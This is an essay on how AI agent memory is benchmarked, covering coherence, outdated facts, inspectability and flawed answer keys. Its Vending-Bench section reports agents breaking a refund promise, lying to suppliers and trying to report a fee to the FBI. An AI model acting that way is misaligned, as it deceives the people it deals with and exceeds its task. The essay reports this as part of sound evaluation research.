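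The rule also favours a system that brings up old information at every opportunity, so a fair test needs cases in which the agent should not bring up a memory. *TriggerBench* (2026), which tests whether models remember to act on something later, includes such cases. One of its experiments varied only how the user had stated the original constraint. GPT-4.1, by now an old model, acted on the constraint 57.4% of the time when the user had merely implied it, and every time when the user had added a request for a reminder. But its score on the cases where it should not have brought up the memory fell from 82.4% to 73.2%.

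It is debatable whether this belongs under faithful recall. Under a narrow definition, an agent that ignores the exam is unhelpful but not unfaithful. But users act on advice as well as facts, and advice that ignores the exam can mislead them as much as a wrong date. Comparing LoCoMo with LoCoMo-Plus can't settle the question, because the two sets of questions concern different facts as well as different ways of using them. Graf and Mandler's design would avoid this problem because it changes only the request. If the agent can report what the user said about her exam but ignores the exam when she asks about the series, it remembers the exam but has failed to apply it. Until such tests exist, unprompted use should have a separate score.

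## Measuring coherence

The Bergen experiment had problems because its definition of coherence, "no records contradict each other", was less exact than it seemed. People who test agents also use "coherent" to mean at least three other things. Each meaning needs its own test, though all of these tests miss something.

| Meaning | A test | A case the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: no stored records contradict each other | Give a judge every pair of records and count the pairs that can't both be true | "She flies on Monday or Tuesday", "she doesn't fly on Monday" and "she doesn't fly on Tuesday" clash only when read together |
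| Propagation: a change reaches every fact that depends on it | Change one fact, then ask about the facts that depend on it | The agent works out the right answer each time, but the store keeps the old values |
| Chronology: the records give one account of what was true when | Ask for a fact's past values in order | The order is right but the dates are wrong, so the store puts the user in Oslo during a month she spent in Lyon |
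| Steadiness: the agent keeps to its aims over a long task | Run a long task and count repeated mistakes and abandoned plans | The agent steadily carries out a bad plan |

Steadiness is a property of the whole agent, whereas consistency and chronology belong to the memory store alone. Something other than memory may therefore cause a low steadiness score.

### One change in a store of five facts

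Suppose a store holds five facts about the woman in Lyon:

1. She lives in Lyon.
2. Her nearest airport is Lyon–Saint Exupéry.
3. She takes the Rhônexpress tram to her nearest airport.
4. She walks from home to her dentist in the rue Garibaldi.
5. She rides the Lyon metro to work.

She moves, and the write stage adds "lives in Oslo". The six records make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, and the number of contradictions among them depends on the counting rule. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as two records with the same key (the thing the record is about) and incompatible values. By that rule the store has one contradiction, between the two home cities. A judge who knows some geography would find five, because living in Oslo clashes with each of the five old records.

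The table compares three ways to repair the store. "I don't know" counts as the right answer to questions about the woman's current tram, dentist and commute, because she hasn't yet mentioned new ones.

| State of the store | Contradictions by key | Contradictions with general knowledge | Facts with only the right current answer | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair: "lives in Oslo" added | 1 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
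| Repair A: Oslo replaces Lyon as her home | 0 | 4 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Repair B: Oslo's airport also replaces Lyon's, and the other three facts disappear | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Repair C: every old fact gets an end date, and the new facts join them | 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Counting by key gives repair A a perfect result even though four of its five facts are out of date. Neither way of counting can tell repair B from repair C, although only C could answer a question about last year's dentist. (In C, two records contradict each other only if their dates overlap.)

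A tester should publish the number of contradictions as well as their share of all pairs. Before repair, five of the 15 pairs are contradictory, or a third. If the store also held 94 unrelated records, the same five contradictions would be 0.1% of 4,950 pairs, but the woman would be no better off. Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation in a large store, since 10,000 records form about 50 million pairs. A tester who reduces the computation by comparing only records with similar wording will probably miss the contradiction between Oslo and the rue Garibaldi.

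Some recent work favours something like repair C. *PACMI* (2026) tracks which memories depend on which, and treats outdated memories as history that may still be valid. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes cases where an old memory affected the answer even though the agent recognized the newer one, and recommends labelling old memories as active, replaced, contradicted or historical-only.

### Changes that nobody announces

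People seldom tell an assistant which of its records are out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies, but doesn't state, that an earlier one no longer holds. In some, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, the change affects the old fact indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work mentions breaking a leg but not the bike.

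The two remarks sit in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, and three separate questions, or probes, follow:

- State resolution asks directly whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance takes the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The agent should object.
- Implicit policy adaptation asks for something that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning the bike or the leg.

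The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the whole history in its context and passed 55.2% of the probes. When both remarks concerned the same fact, it passed 92% of the direct questions, 71% of the planning questions and 30% of the questions with a false premise. When the change was indirect, it passed 69%, 55% and 14%, respectively. So the model could often identify a fact as outdated, yet still answered as if it were current when the user assumed it was.

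Chao and colleagues' more useful evidence about coherence comes from looking inside one memory system, LightMem. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old record in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update. The old and new records therefore stayed side by side in the store.

Their own prototype, CUPMem, decides at the write stage whether to keep, retire or replace each affected record, or to mark its current value as unknown. It raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from direct questions and questions with false premises. It passed only 32% of the planning questions about changes to the same fact and 43% of those about indirect changes, so repairing the store improved the agent's conduct much less.

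Some of the conflicts are debatable. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, after dry heat drove it indoors. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on holiday, and a careful assistant would surely ask before changing the address.

Goel and colleagues reran the test as part of HEAMS with a newer model, and Mem0 rose from 8.3% in the original study to 48.3%. This rise can't be attributed to better memory, because the model changed and their version also asks all three probes in one conversation, so a question about whether the user still cycles may prepare the agent for the next one. An agent with no memory passed 24% of the planning questions.

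### Facts that depend on other facts

*MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this guesswork by having the user state the dependency. For instance, a user says that if their health condition changes to high blood pressure, they will switch to a drug called Thrynexol (an invented name, so no model can already know the answer). Later the condition changes. The dependent fact, the drug, should now have the value *v*\* = φ(*p*\*), where *p*\* is the new value of the first fact, the condition, and φ is the stated rule. In a longer chain, the next rule takes *v*\* as its input, as when a new city implies a new airport, which implies a new way of getting there. If the user stated no rule for the change, the right answer is that the current value is uncertain.

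Across 100 of these histories, six memory systems averaged 3% on questions with a rule and 2% on those without one, but 62% on repeating a fixed fact exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% across all the benchmark's tasks when given only the relevant facts, so the questions were answerable.

Most of the stores contained both the rule and the change. In one example, the graph store Graphiti returned the rule and the old value but not the change, which ranked too low in the search. Two other systems retrieved the change, but the answering model still gave the old value. Scores on questions with a rule stayed near zero even when the systems retrieved more records.

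The largest improvement came from a system that keeps all its notes in one text file, written by Opus 4.7. When a change arrived, Opus looked for notes that depended on it and updated them immediately. This raised the scores to 32% with a rule and 60% without one, at about 23 times the cost. However, the system's score for listing a fact's past values fell from 70% to 20%. That looks like repair B, in which better propagation destroys chronology, although the comparison covers only 20 histories.

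HEAMS uses the same histories in its editability benchmark, where the best systems passed six of 164 questions (3.66%). Every question concerns a fact that *depends* on the edited one, so a system could correct the requested fact every time and still score zero. The marking is also strict, since an answer fails if it gives both the old and new values or says "I don't know". The result is good evidence that changes don't propagate to dependent facts but weak evidence about simple corrections, so Goel and colleagues' conclusion that requests to edit memories usually fail is too broad.

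Both benchmarks give credit for these questions only if the system also answered correctly before the change. Otherwise, an agent with no memory could get credit for withholding a fact it never knew. On HEAMS's deletion questions, such an agent withheld the deleted fact in 94 of 100 cases, and the rule reduced its score to zero. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) scores only the answers after the change, so its MEME scores are not comparable with the original ones.

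Goel and colleagues want memory systems to keep their stored records coherent, but none of HEAMS's benchmarks measures this. STALE and the editability benchmark use the agent's answers to test whether a change has propagated, so a store that lists two home cities for the same person can pass if the search happens to return the right one. HEAMS deletes each store at the end of a test. Counting the contradictions in the store before deleting it, as in the five-fact example, would be a first step toward measuring coherence.

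### The cost of keeping old facts

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) presents Memora, a benchmark that scores answers partly on what they leave out. A program simulates ten users for a week, a month or a quarter and records every memory they add, change or withdraw. In the quarterly version, an average of 14.8 updates or deletions precede a question, compared with two in LongMemEval.

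Each question comes with a list of items that the answer must include and a list of outdated items that it must not. Three language models vote on each item. The score is

max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *A*)),

where *P* is the share of required items present, *A* is the share of outdated items absent, and λ is the share of outdated items among all the items on both lists. When the score is above zero, this simplifies: with *n* items in total, each outdated item in the answer costs 1/*n*. If "Oslo" is required and "Lyon" is outdated, the answer "Oslo or Lyon" scores 0.5. If a question has nine required items and one outdated one, the same kind of mistake costs only 0.1, even if the outdated item is a drug that the user must no longer take.

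The rule can also penalize a good answer. A judge who applied the list literally would mark down "You moved from Lyon to Oslo" because it mentions the outdated city. Uddin and colleagues found that both language models and memory agents frequently reused invalid memories, and that the agents did only marginally better than the models alone.

Outdated facts can make an agent with memory perform worse than one without it, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier. Their simulated agent had to choose the right tool for 160 tasks in a row, and they repeated the series with 50 random seeds. For one block of 40 tasks, the accepted tool changed without warning. The agent succeeded on 21.0% of these tasks with append-only memory, which keeps every record active, and on 30.9% with no memory. It succeeded on 95.0% with Zhou and colleagues' own system, which withdraws a record after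 enough contrary evidence but keeps it in an archive. In a similar series about changing user preferences, the agent scored 13.8% with append-only memory and 83.7% with no memory.

Their explanation is that memory does net harm if ξη is greater than *b*, where ξ is the chance that an outdated record comes up, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* is the benefit from records that are still correct. If ξ is 0.8, η is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, for example, the harm is 0.4, so the agent would do better without its memory.

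But neither of these two experiments used a language model. A fixed program made the choices, which isolates the effect of memory but doesn't show how often a real assistant follows an outdated record. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model to answer questions from MemoryAgentBench. Append-only memory scored 58.3% and their system scored 89.0%, but they don't report a score for the model without memory. On a much longer version of the test, append-only memory scored 35% and their system scored 0%.

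*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gives some idea of how language models handle conflicting records. When a search returned old and new values together, the agents averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. The paper provisionally recommends overwriting facts that change, such as addresses and schedules. Overwriting is reasonable for an address but, as tests of long tasks show, risky for a record of what has already gone wrong.

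### Steady conduct and the vending machine

*AMBER* (2026) compares two kinds of memory in agents doing long tasks on the web. When agents rewrote their memory at each step, only 25.6% of runs still had a record of an error message after two steps, and 0.8% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory. This is a good measure of steadiness because it counts a specific fault and links it to the loss of specific information from memory.

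The best-known test of "long-term coherence" is much less direct. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. Its context holds only recent events, so it can keep notes and search a database. The score is what the business is worth at the end.

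Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, averaged about $2,218 over five runs, while a single human player made $844. In its worst run the model sold nothing and ended with $476. In another it called the daily fee a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson expected such breakdowns to begin when the context filled up, but they found no clear relation and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. This rules out a full context as the explanation, but the memory system could still be at fault, because an agent can also fail by writing a bad note or never reading a good one.

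Andon Labs later released Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of its methods had little to do with coherence. Andon Labs reported that it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, and lied to suppliers to get better prices. An agent that kept perfect records but treated customers and suppliers honestly might well have earned less.

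Knowledge of retail prices, skill at bargaining and luck with customers can also raise the balance. Profit is therefore a fair measure of how well an agent runs a vending machine, but it doesn't isolate coherence. A tester could measure coherence more directly by running the same model with and without its notes, and by counting specific lapses, such as reordering stock that is already on its way.

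### Incoherence as variance

Alexander Hägele and colleagues use the word in a statistical sense in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in 2026. They run a model many times on the same task and divide its error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. For numerical answers, the average squared error equals bias² + variance, and incoherence is the share due to variance:

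incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the woman moves in 10 days and a tester asks two agents four times how many days are left. The first says 8 every time. Its bias is −2 and its variance is 0, so its incoherence is 0. The second says 6, 10, 14 and 10. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 8, so its incoherence is 1. The first agent gets the better coherence score even though it is never right and the second is right half the time.

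Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The finding bears on how consistently models behave, but it doesn't measure the coherence of a memory store. If a store lists two home cities for the same person, the agent's answers may vary, but if it lists one wrong city, the agent will give the same wrong answer every time. Answers can also vary because a language model picks its words with some randomness.

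To separate these causes, a tester can repeat a question with the store fixed, then rebuild the store several times from the same history and ask again after each rebuild. Any extra variation in the second experiment comes from the write stage, and it could be large. Zhang reports in *Useful memories become faulty* that the same experiences produced different memories when the agent rewrote them on different schedules. After one such process, which started from correct solutions, GPT-5.4 failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory.

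### Coherent and wrong

None of these tests can establish that a memory is true, because a memory can be wrong without contradicting anything else in the store. *Magnolia* (2026) gives a small example from computational chemistry. The agent it describes had an outdated setting in its memory store and used it in run after run until someone corrected the entry.

Agreement between records is some evidence of truth if the records have independent sources. If the woman, her employer and her landlord each mention Oslo, they are unlikely to all be mistaken. But if consolidation has copied one careless note into three places, the agreement adds no evidence. A test for contradictions gives both memory stores the same score, because the records agree in each.

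A system can even score better on such a test by deleting evidence. In July the woman's brother wrote that she was staying in Lyon for good, although she had said she would move in October. A store that records both claims as plain facts contains a contradiction, and deleting the brother's claim removes the contradiction. But then the agent can't tell her what he thought, or warn her that he may be making plans on the wrong assumption. It is better to record who said what, because "her brother says she is staying" and "she says she is moving" are both true and don't contradict each other.

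Keeping only the later side of a family misunderstanding does little harm. But if two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, a memory that keeps only the later opinion could do real harm, because the next doctor needs to know that the question is open. A test of coherence should therefore include both outdated facts and unresolved disagreements, with separate scores for retiring the facts and keeping the disagreements. A system that deletes one side of every conflict would score well on retiring outdated facts but fail on keeping disagreements.

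## Measuring inspectability

A doctor who wants to know whether an agent's memory holds both opinions on a diagnosis can open the store and look, or ask the agent. Tracing an answer to the records behind it, as inspectability requires, takes several things at once, and a system can have some of them without the rest. Suppose the woman in Lyon wants to know why her agent keeps suggesting dentists in Oslo. She would need five things:

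- **Access.** She can open the store and read it.
- **A complete and true report.** If she asks what the store holds, or reads a summary of it, nothing is missing or false.
- **Provenance.** She can see where each record came from, such as her own message in March or her brother's email in July.
- **Prediction.** Once she has read the records, she can tell what the agent will do next.
- **Influence.** The records she can read are the ones that drive the agent's behavior.

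Users who can open an agent's memory may still not see everything it stores. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a privacy audit of commercial agents, distinguishes visible memory, which users can open, from internal memory, which may be hidden from them. When a user asks MilaMem, a prototype that Goel and colleagues built for HEAMS, to delete a record, it hides the record from its search but keeps the original in a raw log, so a user who looked only at the searchable records would think it was gone.

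A memory store can also be easy to inspect and still contain errors. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents had stored about proposals that nobody had acknowledged. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals appeared as confirmed information. For example, if an agent suggested a dentist and the user never replied, the store might list that dentist as the user's choice.

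A list of records also doesn't show what the system threw away. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes Lita, a companion agent that ran for about a month with nine colleagues, who could list what it remembered about them. Lita was supposed to merge repeated observations about a person and grow more confident in them. Its test for repetition split sentences at the spaces, and the Japanese entries had none, so it never found a match. Lita made 402 observations about its users and lost 296 of them, and it lost a larger share for the people who talked to it most. The colleagues still rated "understood my interests" at the midpoint of the scale. There were only nine answers, all anonymous, so nobody can say how the fault affected any one person's rating. The fault could be seen in the write logs, but the colleagues had no way to notice it from the list of memories.

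### Notes, graphs, vectors and weights

The form of the store makes some of the five parts easier and others harder.

| | Plain-text notes | Graph | Vector store | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can open the files | A viewer or query language helps | The text beside each vector is readable, the vector is not | There are no separate records to open |
| Complete and true report | A copy of all the files, if there is no other store | A full export, which may be very long | An export of the texts | Only what testing the model brings out |
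| Provenance | Present if the writer noted it | Each link can carry its source | Each text can carry its source | Usually lost in training |
| Prediction | Easy with ten notes, hard with thousands | Easy for one link, harder for chains | Hard, because it depends on which texts the search returns | Hard without running the model |
| Testing influence | Change the sentence and any repeats of it | Change the link | Change the text and recompute its vector | Needs special editing methods |

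Memory stored in a model's weights is the least inspectable, though how much so depends on its design. *Engram Injection* (2026) put new facts into a bank of separate units inside a model. Removing the units for one set of facts cut recall of those facts from 98% to 1%, while recall of another set stayed at 97%. A developer could therefore delete selected facts from this memory, but a user still couldn't read it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a review of memory in brains and language models, concludes that no system can yet delete one complete memory without changing related knowledge.

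Plain text looks best in the table, partly because the comparison is for a small store. In a store with thousands of files, few people would find one bad sentence.

### The HEAMS transparency benchmark

The transparency benchmark in HEAMS tests the report. Goel and colleagues made its 320 scenarios from the long synthetic conversations in BEAM, an existing benchmark. In each scenario, the software loads an empty memory system with excerpts on one topic (usually up to six, but up to ten for some questions) and up to two unrelated excerpts. Each excerpt carries details such as its source and recorded time. The agent then gets one audit question and an instruction to search its memory before answering.

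In 80 scenarios, the user asks what the memory holds on a topic, and in another 80, the stored facts conflict or have changed. In four groups of 40, the user asks respectively for a full list, details such as dates, the sources of facts, and something the memory doesn't contain.

The language model GPT-4o-mini grades each answer on one criterion at a time, giving 1 for full compliance, 0.5 for partial compliance and 0 for failure. Every answer has a criterion specific to its type of question. Most also have one or more of three general criteria: whether the answer contains the relevant content and nothing made up, whether it attributes facts correctly, and whether it leaves out the unrelated excerpts.

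Suppose the woman asks what the agent has stored about her move. The agent reports both June and October and leaves out an unrelated note about her niece, but it doesn't make clear that October replaced June. If it gets 1, 1 and 0.5 on the three criteria, its average for this scenario is 0.83. The benchmark's main score is the mean of these averages across all scenarios. The strict pass rate counts only scenarios with full marks on every criterion, so this one would fail.

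The last two columns show how often answers got full marks on two of the criteria.

| System | Average score | Strict pass rate | Separates current from outdated facts | Attributes facts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context (recent entries go into the prompt word for word) | 84.0% | 58.4% | 46.3% | 56.7% |
| MilaMem (keeps entries as written and searches them) | 82.6% | 51.6% | 37.5% | 43.3% |
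| HippoRAG 2 (graph with the original passages) | 81.6% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 44.8% |
| Mem0 (short extracted facts) | 80.7% | 49.1% | 36.3% | 32.8% |
| Letta (an internal agent edits the memory) | 65.9% | 34.7% | 25.0% | 1.5% |
| No memory | 35.2% | 15.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The averages make the systems look better than they are. An agent with no memory gets 35.2%, mostly because it truthfully answers that it has nothing stored and because it can't reveal unrelated excerpts it never received. If 35.2% counts as zero, Letta is a little under halfway to a perfect score and the in-context system is about three-quarters of the way. The strict rates are lower, since even the best system fell short somewhere in four out of ten scenarios.

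Scores for identifying sources depend heavily on the criterion. Mem0 got full marks on all 40 questions that asked where facts came from, but on only a third of the 67 checks for correct attribution, which also penalize invented times and identifiers.

The benchmark measures the agent's account of its memory, and nobody inspects the store. The judge compares the answer with the excerpts that the software tried to load, whether or not they survived the write stage. If Mem0 drops the change to October while extracting facts, an agent that reports Mem0's records perfectly will lose marks. It is worse if the write stage invents "speaks Norwegian" and the agent reports it. The user has then learned exactly what an audit should reveal, but a judge who follows the rubric would treat the agent's statement as an unsupported claim.

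A tester could fix both problems by exporting the store after loading, then grading the answer against the export. The tester could also score the export separately against the original excerpts. *MemAudit* similarly distinguishes evidence that a system never wrote from evidence that it wrote but couldn't retrieve.

The scenarios are also small. Each has about a dozen excerpts, which fit easily into a prompt, unlike a year of conversations. This helps explain why the in-context system came first. The excerpts are labeled as target or background, and these labels may reach the agent and make its task easier. Goel and colleagues ran each system once and haven't checked the judge against human graders, so the gap of about three points between the top four systems means little. Letta's much lower score is harder to attribute to chance, but the score is for Letta as connected to HEAMS, which can't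 use all of Letta's features.

### Claims that keep their source

Provenance helps the agent as well as the person inspecting it. For 14 of Spencer's fictional users, the emails included a planted claim from someone else, and a question tested whether the agent would repeat it as fact. Spencer ran each question three times.

One store was a graph that recorded such claims only as claims, with the name of whoever made them. The agent had no failures in 42 trials when it used this graph, and none when it read the raw transcript, where it could still see that the words came from a received email. Two stores that rewrote their material as plain statements each led to failures on two of the 14 questions. One of them belonged to the layered design that was the most accurate overall.

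The sample is too small to establish much. Running the same question three times reveals little about how the agent would do on new questions, so the effective sample size is 14. An agent with a true failure rate of 19% would still pass 14 questions in a row about one time in 20, so 19% is the upper end of the 95% range. Spencer considers even that optimistic because the questions came from similar templates. The comparison with the rewritten stores is weaker still. If two stores were equally vulnerable and the agent failed two questions, each with only one of the stores, both failures would be on the same store half the time by chance.

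A second test used six emails, ranging from an absurd lottery win to a message from someone posing as a known contact. The agent with the graph asserted none of the claims, and the agent with a flat store asserted three. Marking a claim "unconfirmed" didn't stop the agent from asserting it later. Spencer thinks the record has to preserve the distinction between what the user said and what others said, either with a type of link or by keeping the original wording. That seems plausible, but the systems also differed in how they searched and presented their records, and the test didn't include emails written to get around a particular defense.

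### Forecasting the agent from its store

A reader who understands a memory should be able to predict what the agent will do with it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) similarly tested whether a person who has read a model's explanation of one answer can predict its answers to related questions, a property called counterfactual simulatability.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. In one phase, participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the model's answer. They then predicted its answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a *sports* car. In the other phase, they also saw the model's explanation before predicting. The gain in correct predictions measures how useful the explanation is.

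For agent memory, the store can take the place of the explanation:

1. The tester picks new requests with a few possible outcomes, such as the city in which the agent books a dentist. Free text is a poor choice because, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes, a good explanation may narrow down what a model will write without revealing the exact words.
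2. She assigns readers at random to two groups. Everyone sees the request and a description of the agent, but only one group sees the store, for a fixed time.
3. Readers forecast what the agent *will* do, which may differ from what it should do. They can also answer "can't tell".
4. She runs the agent several times on each request, since its choices vary. If it picks Oslo in 70% of runs, no single forecast can be right more than 70% of the time.
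5. She subtracts the accuracy of the readers without the store from that of the readers with it.

The result depends on how much the readers could already guess. When Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, the same explanations, written by a model after answering, raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by 31.5 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by 15.6, because the stronger predictor needed them less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a normalized gain that stays informative as models improve. A simple version divides the gain by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 80% to 90% counts as half of the possible gain.

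Language models could replace the human readers here at much lower cost, but their forecasts wouldn't show whether a person can find and use the information in the store, as human forecasts do. A model can read 10,000 records in one pass, so its forecasts show only whether the information is there.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, describe a case where a forecast would have been easy. They left 13 copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no task and with text files as memory. Twelve recorded a way to combine jumping with moving. The thirteenth didn't, and it never got onto a raised platform in those thirty hours or in later tests.

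### Changing one record

Predicting an agent's behavior accurately from its records doesn't prove that the records cause that behavior. The agent might be working from the old transcripts, and the records might be an accurate summary of them. The behavior would then match the records because both come from the transcripts, much as thunder matches lightning in Borsboom's example.

An editing test can separate these cases. The tester copies the store, changes one visible record in the copy, and asks readers to write down which of the agent's choices will change and how. Then she runs the agent with each version. She also edits records that should make no difference, to find out how often the agent's choices change anyway.

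Cloos and colleagues did something close to this with three of their agents, running each edited and unedited version five times per task. One agent had learned to make extra building blocks by throwing a rock. After they erased every mention of this from its files, it built an average of two towers in an hour instead of six, and its scores on three other tasks did not change. Another agent had wrongly recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after they removed that belief.

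The third agent's file included a note on how to throw a block while jumping. Without the note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. But in a separate task it got more objects up there, perhaps because it went back to carrying them. A reader of the file could have forecast the delay, but the improvement would have been much harder to foresee, which is a good reason to collect forecasts before editing the file.

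*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) copied agents mid-task, just after they had lost their earlier context, and replaced their whole memory files. Success rates fell by 14.1 percentage points on average with blank files and by 11.5 points with files from a different task. The contents of the memory files clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show which record mattered or whether someone reading the files would have known which one did.

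Any change to an agent's context can alter its behavior, whatever the text means, so a memory can change an agent's actions without guiding them. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), a study of robots, makes this distinction in its title. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) therefore compares helpful and misleading memories with a control memory from the same website but about a different task.

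*MemoSync* (2026), a tool for managing the memory of coding agents, offers a less demanding check. After each turn, a separate process reads the exchange and gives every memory in the agent's context one of four verdicts: the agent violated it, it shaped the work, it did not apply, or it had no visible effect. In one example, a stored rule required amounts in whole cents, and the audit showed that the agent had recorded 12.5 for an order of $12.50. The check works well for violations, but the "shaped" verdict is weaker because an agent that would have used whole cents anyway would produce the same transcript.

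The following results are invented. They show how forecasting and editing can disagree about two systems.

| Invented result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts without the store | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Correct forecasts with the store | 72 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Choices that changed as forecast after a relevant edit | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Choices that changed after an irrelevant edit | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

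Both stores raise accuracy by 27 of a possible 55 points (49%), but relevant edits to B's store have no more effect than irrelevant ones. B's owner can therefore read the notes to learn what the agent will probably do but can't correct the agent by correcting a note, whereas A's owner can usually do both.

The 12 edits in A may have failed because the agent didn't use the record, or because it found the old fact in a second copy or in another record that depended on it. Cloos and colleagues avoided the problem of second copies by erasing every mention of a piece of knowledge, which tests whether that knowledge matters. Changing a single record tests the kind of edit most users would make.

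### Store, interface or reader

The five parts of inspectability are not all properties of the same component. Provenance has to be in the memory store, because an interface can't display a source that the system discarded when it wrote the memory. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, deployed assistants let users inspect or delete some memories but rarely show which earlier records a derived memory came from.

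Access depends mostly on the interface. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) treats inspectable and editable memory as a user interface feature and proposes that regulators stop developers from burying it in a settings menu. Influence depends on the model and the harness as well as the memory store, since the same notes may guide one model and not another. Prediction also depends on the reader. A developer might trace a fault through an exported graph in five minutes, while an ordinary user might give up.

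Calling a store inspectable therefore makes little sense without specifying for whom and through what view. A forecasting score should come with a description of the readers, the screen they used and the time they had. If forecasts improve when the tester changes only the screen, the improvement is due to the interface.

Goel and colleagues also distinguish between behavioral and architectural properties. Behavioral properties concern what a system does in a concrete scenario, so a benchmark can test them. Architectural properties concern its design, such as whether users have a screen for managing memories or can move them to another product, and they document these on a card that accompanies the system. Under this distinction, answering audit questions truthfully is a behavioral property, while having a page that lists every record is an architectural one.

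Distinguishing a system's design features from its behavior is useful because it keeps people from treating a list of features as evidence that they work. But the distinction has no obvious place for whether people can use the memory records. Finding the record behind a bad booking, for example, depends on the person as well as the system. The statement "users can view every memory" could be true on two systems' cards even if one system shows ten notes and the other shows ten thousand.

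## Answer-key errors, lenient judges and scores that do not come from memory

Even when a tester defines a quality carefully, the score can be wrong because the answer key contains mistakes, the judge accepts wrong answers, or the agent gets its answers from somewhere other than its memory. LoCoMo, one of the most widely cited memory benchmarks, has had problems with both its answer key and its judge.

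### Wrong answers in LoCoMo's key

Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked LoCoMo's answer key against the conversations for 1,540 questions and found 99 errors that could change a score, or 6.4%. In one case the key names a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the speaker only calls it "this beauty", and the photo's caption mentions a red sports car. The car's model name appears only in a phrase someone used to search for a stock photo, and no memory system receives that phrase. In another case a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the key gives the Sunday. For 24 questions the key credits a statement to the wrong person, so a system that keeps track of who said what will contradict the key.

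Penfield works on its own memory project, so it has an interest in casting doubt on its rivals' scores. But it published all 99 errors and its scripts, and other researchers have found errors at about the same rate. *LazyMem* (2026), a paper on a different memory system, reports that people who checked 314 LoCoMo questions found 19 wrong answer keys, or 6.1%.

Penfield Labs puts a perfect system's maximum score at about 93.6%. That assumes the judge rejects every right answer that contradicts a wrong key, which a lenient judge won't always do. The errors matter more when people compare systems. A two-point gap on 1,540 questions is about 31 questions, so 99 wrong keys could easily reverse it if they hurt one system more than the other. The 24 questions with the wrong speaker in the key would affect systems unequally, because they penalize only those that get the speaker right. Flawed questions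 also affected rankings on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, where DeepSeek-R1 went from third from the bottom to second from the top after reviewers dealt with 88 of them, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*.

Reading every question takes a lot of work, so the Stanford researchers looked for suspicious patterns in the results. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak models get right, an expert reads it. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged this way were flawed. The method assumes that all the questions measure one ability, which may not be true of a memory benchmark. In the MEME experiments, for example, a change that made a system better at updating dependent facts made it worse at listing past values. A sound question about past values could then look faulty because the systems that did best elsewhere failed it. Testers should run this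 check separately for each ability.

The audit did not cover LoCoMo's other 446 questions, which a system should decline to answer. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that the answer key is empty for 444 of them, and that a scoring script distributed with Mem0's code marks every response to a question with an empty key as wrong, even a correct refusal. Leaving these questions out avoids the bug, but a score on the other 1,540 doesn't measure whether a system declines when it should.

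### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Many published LoCoMo scores come from GPT-4o-mini, an old, cheap model, acting as the judge. Penfield Labs wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions and graded them with the same model and instructions. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of the answers that were on the right topic but missed every detail. If the question is when the user moved to Oslo, "she talked about her plans to relocate" would be such an answer. A system that finds the right conversation but extracts nothing useful from it will produce many answers like this.

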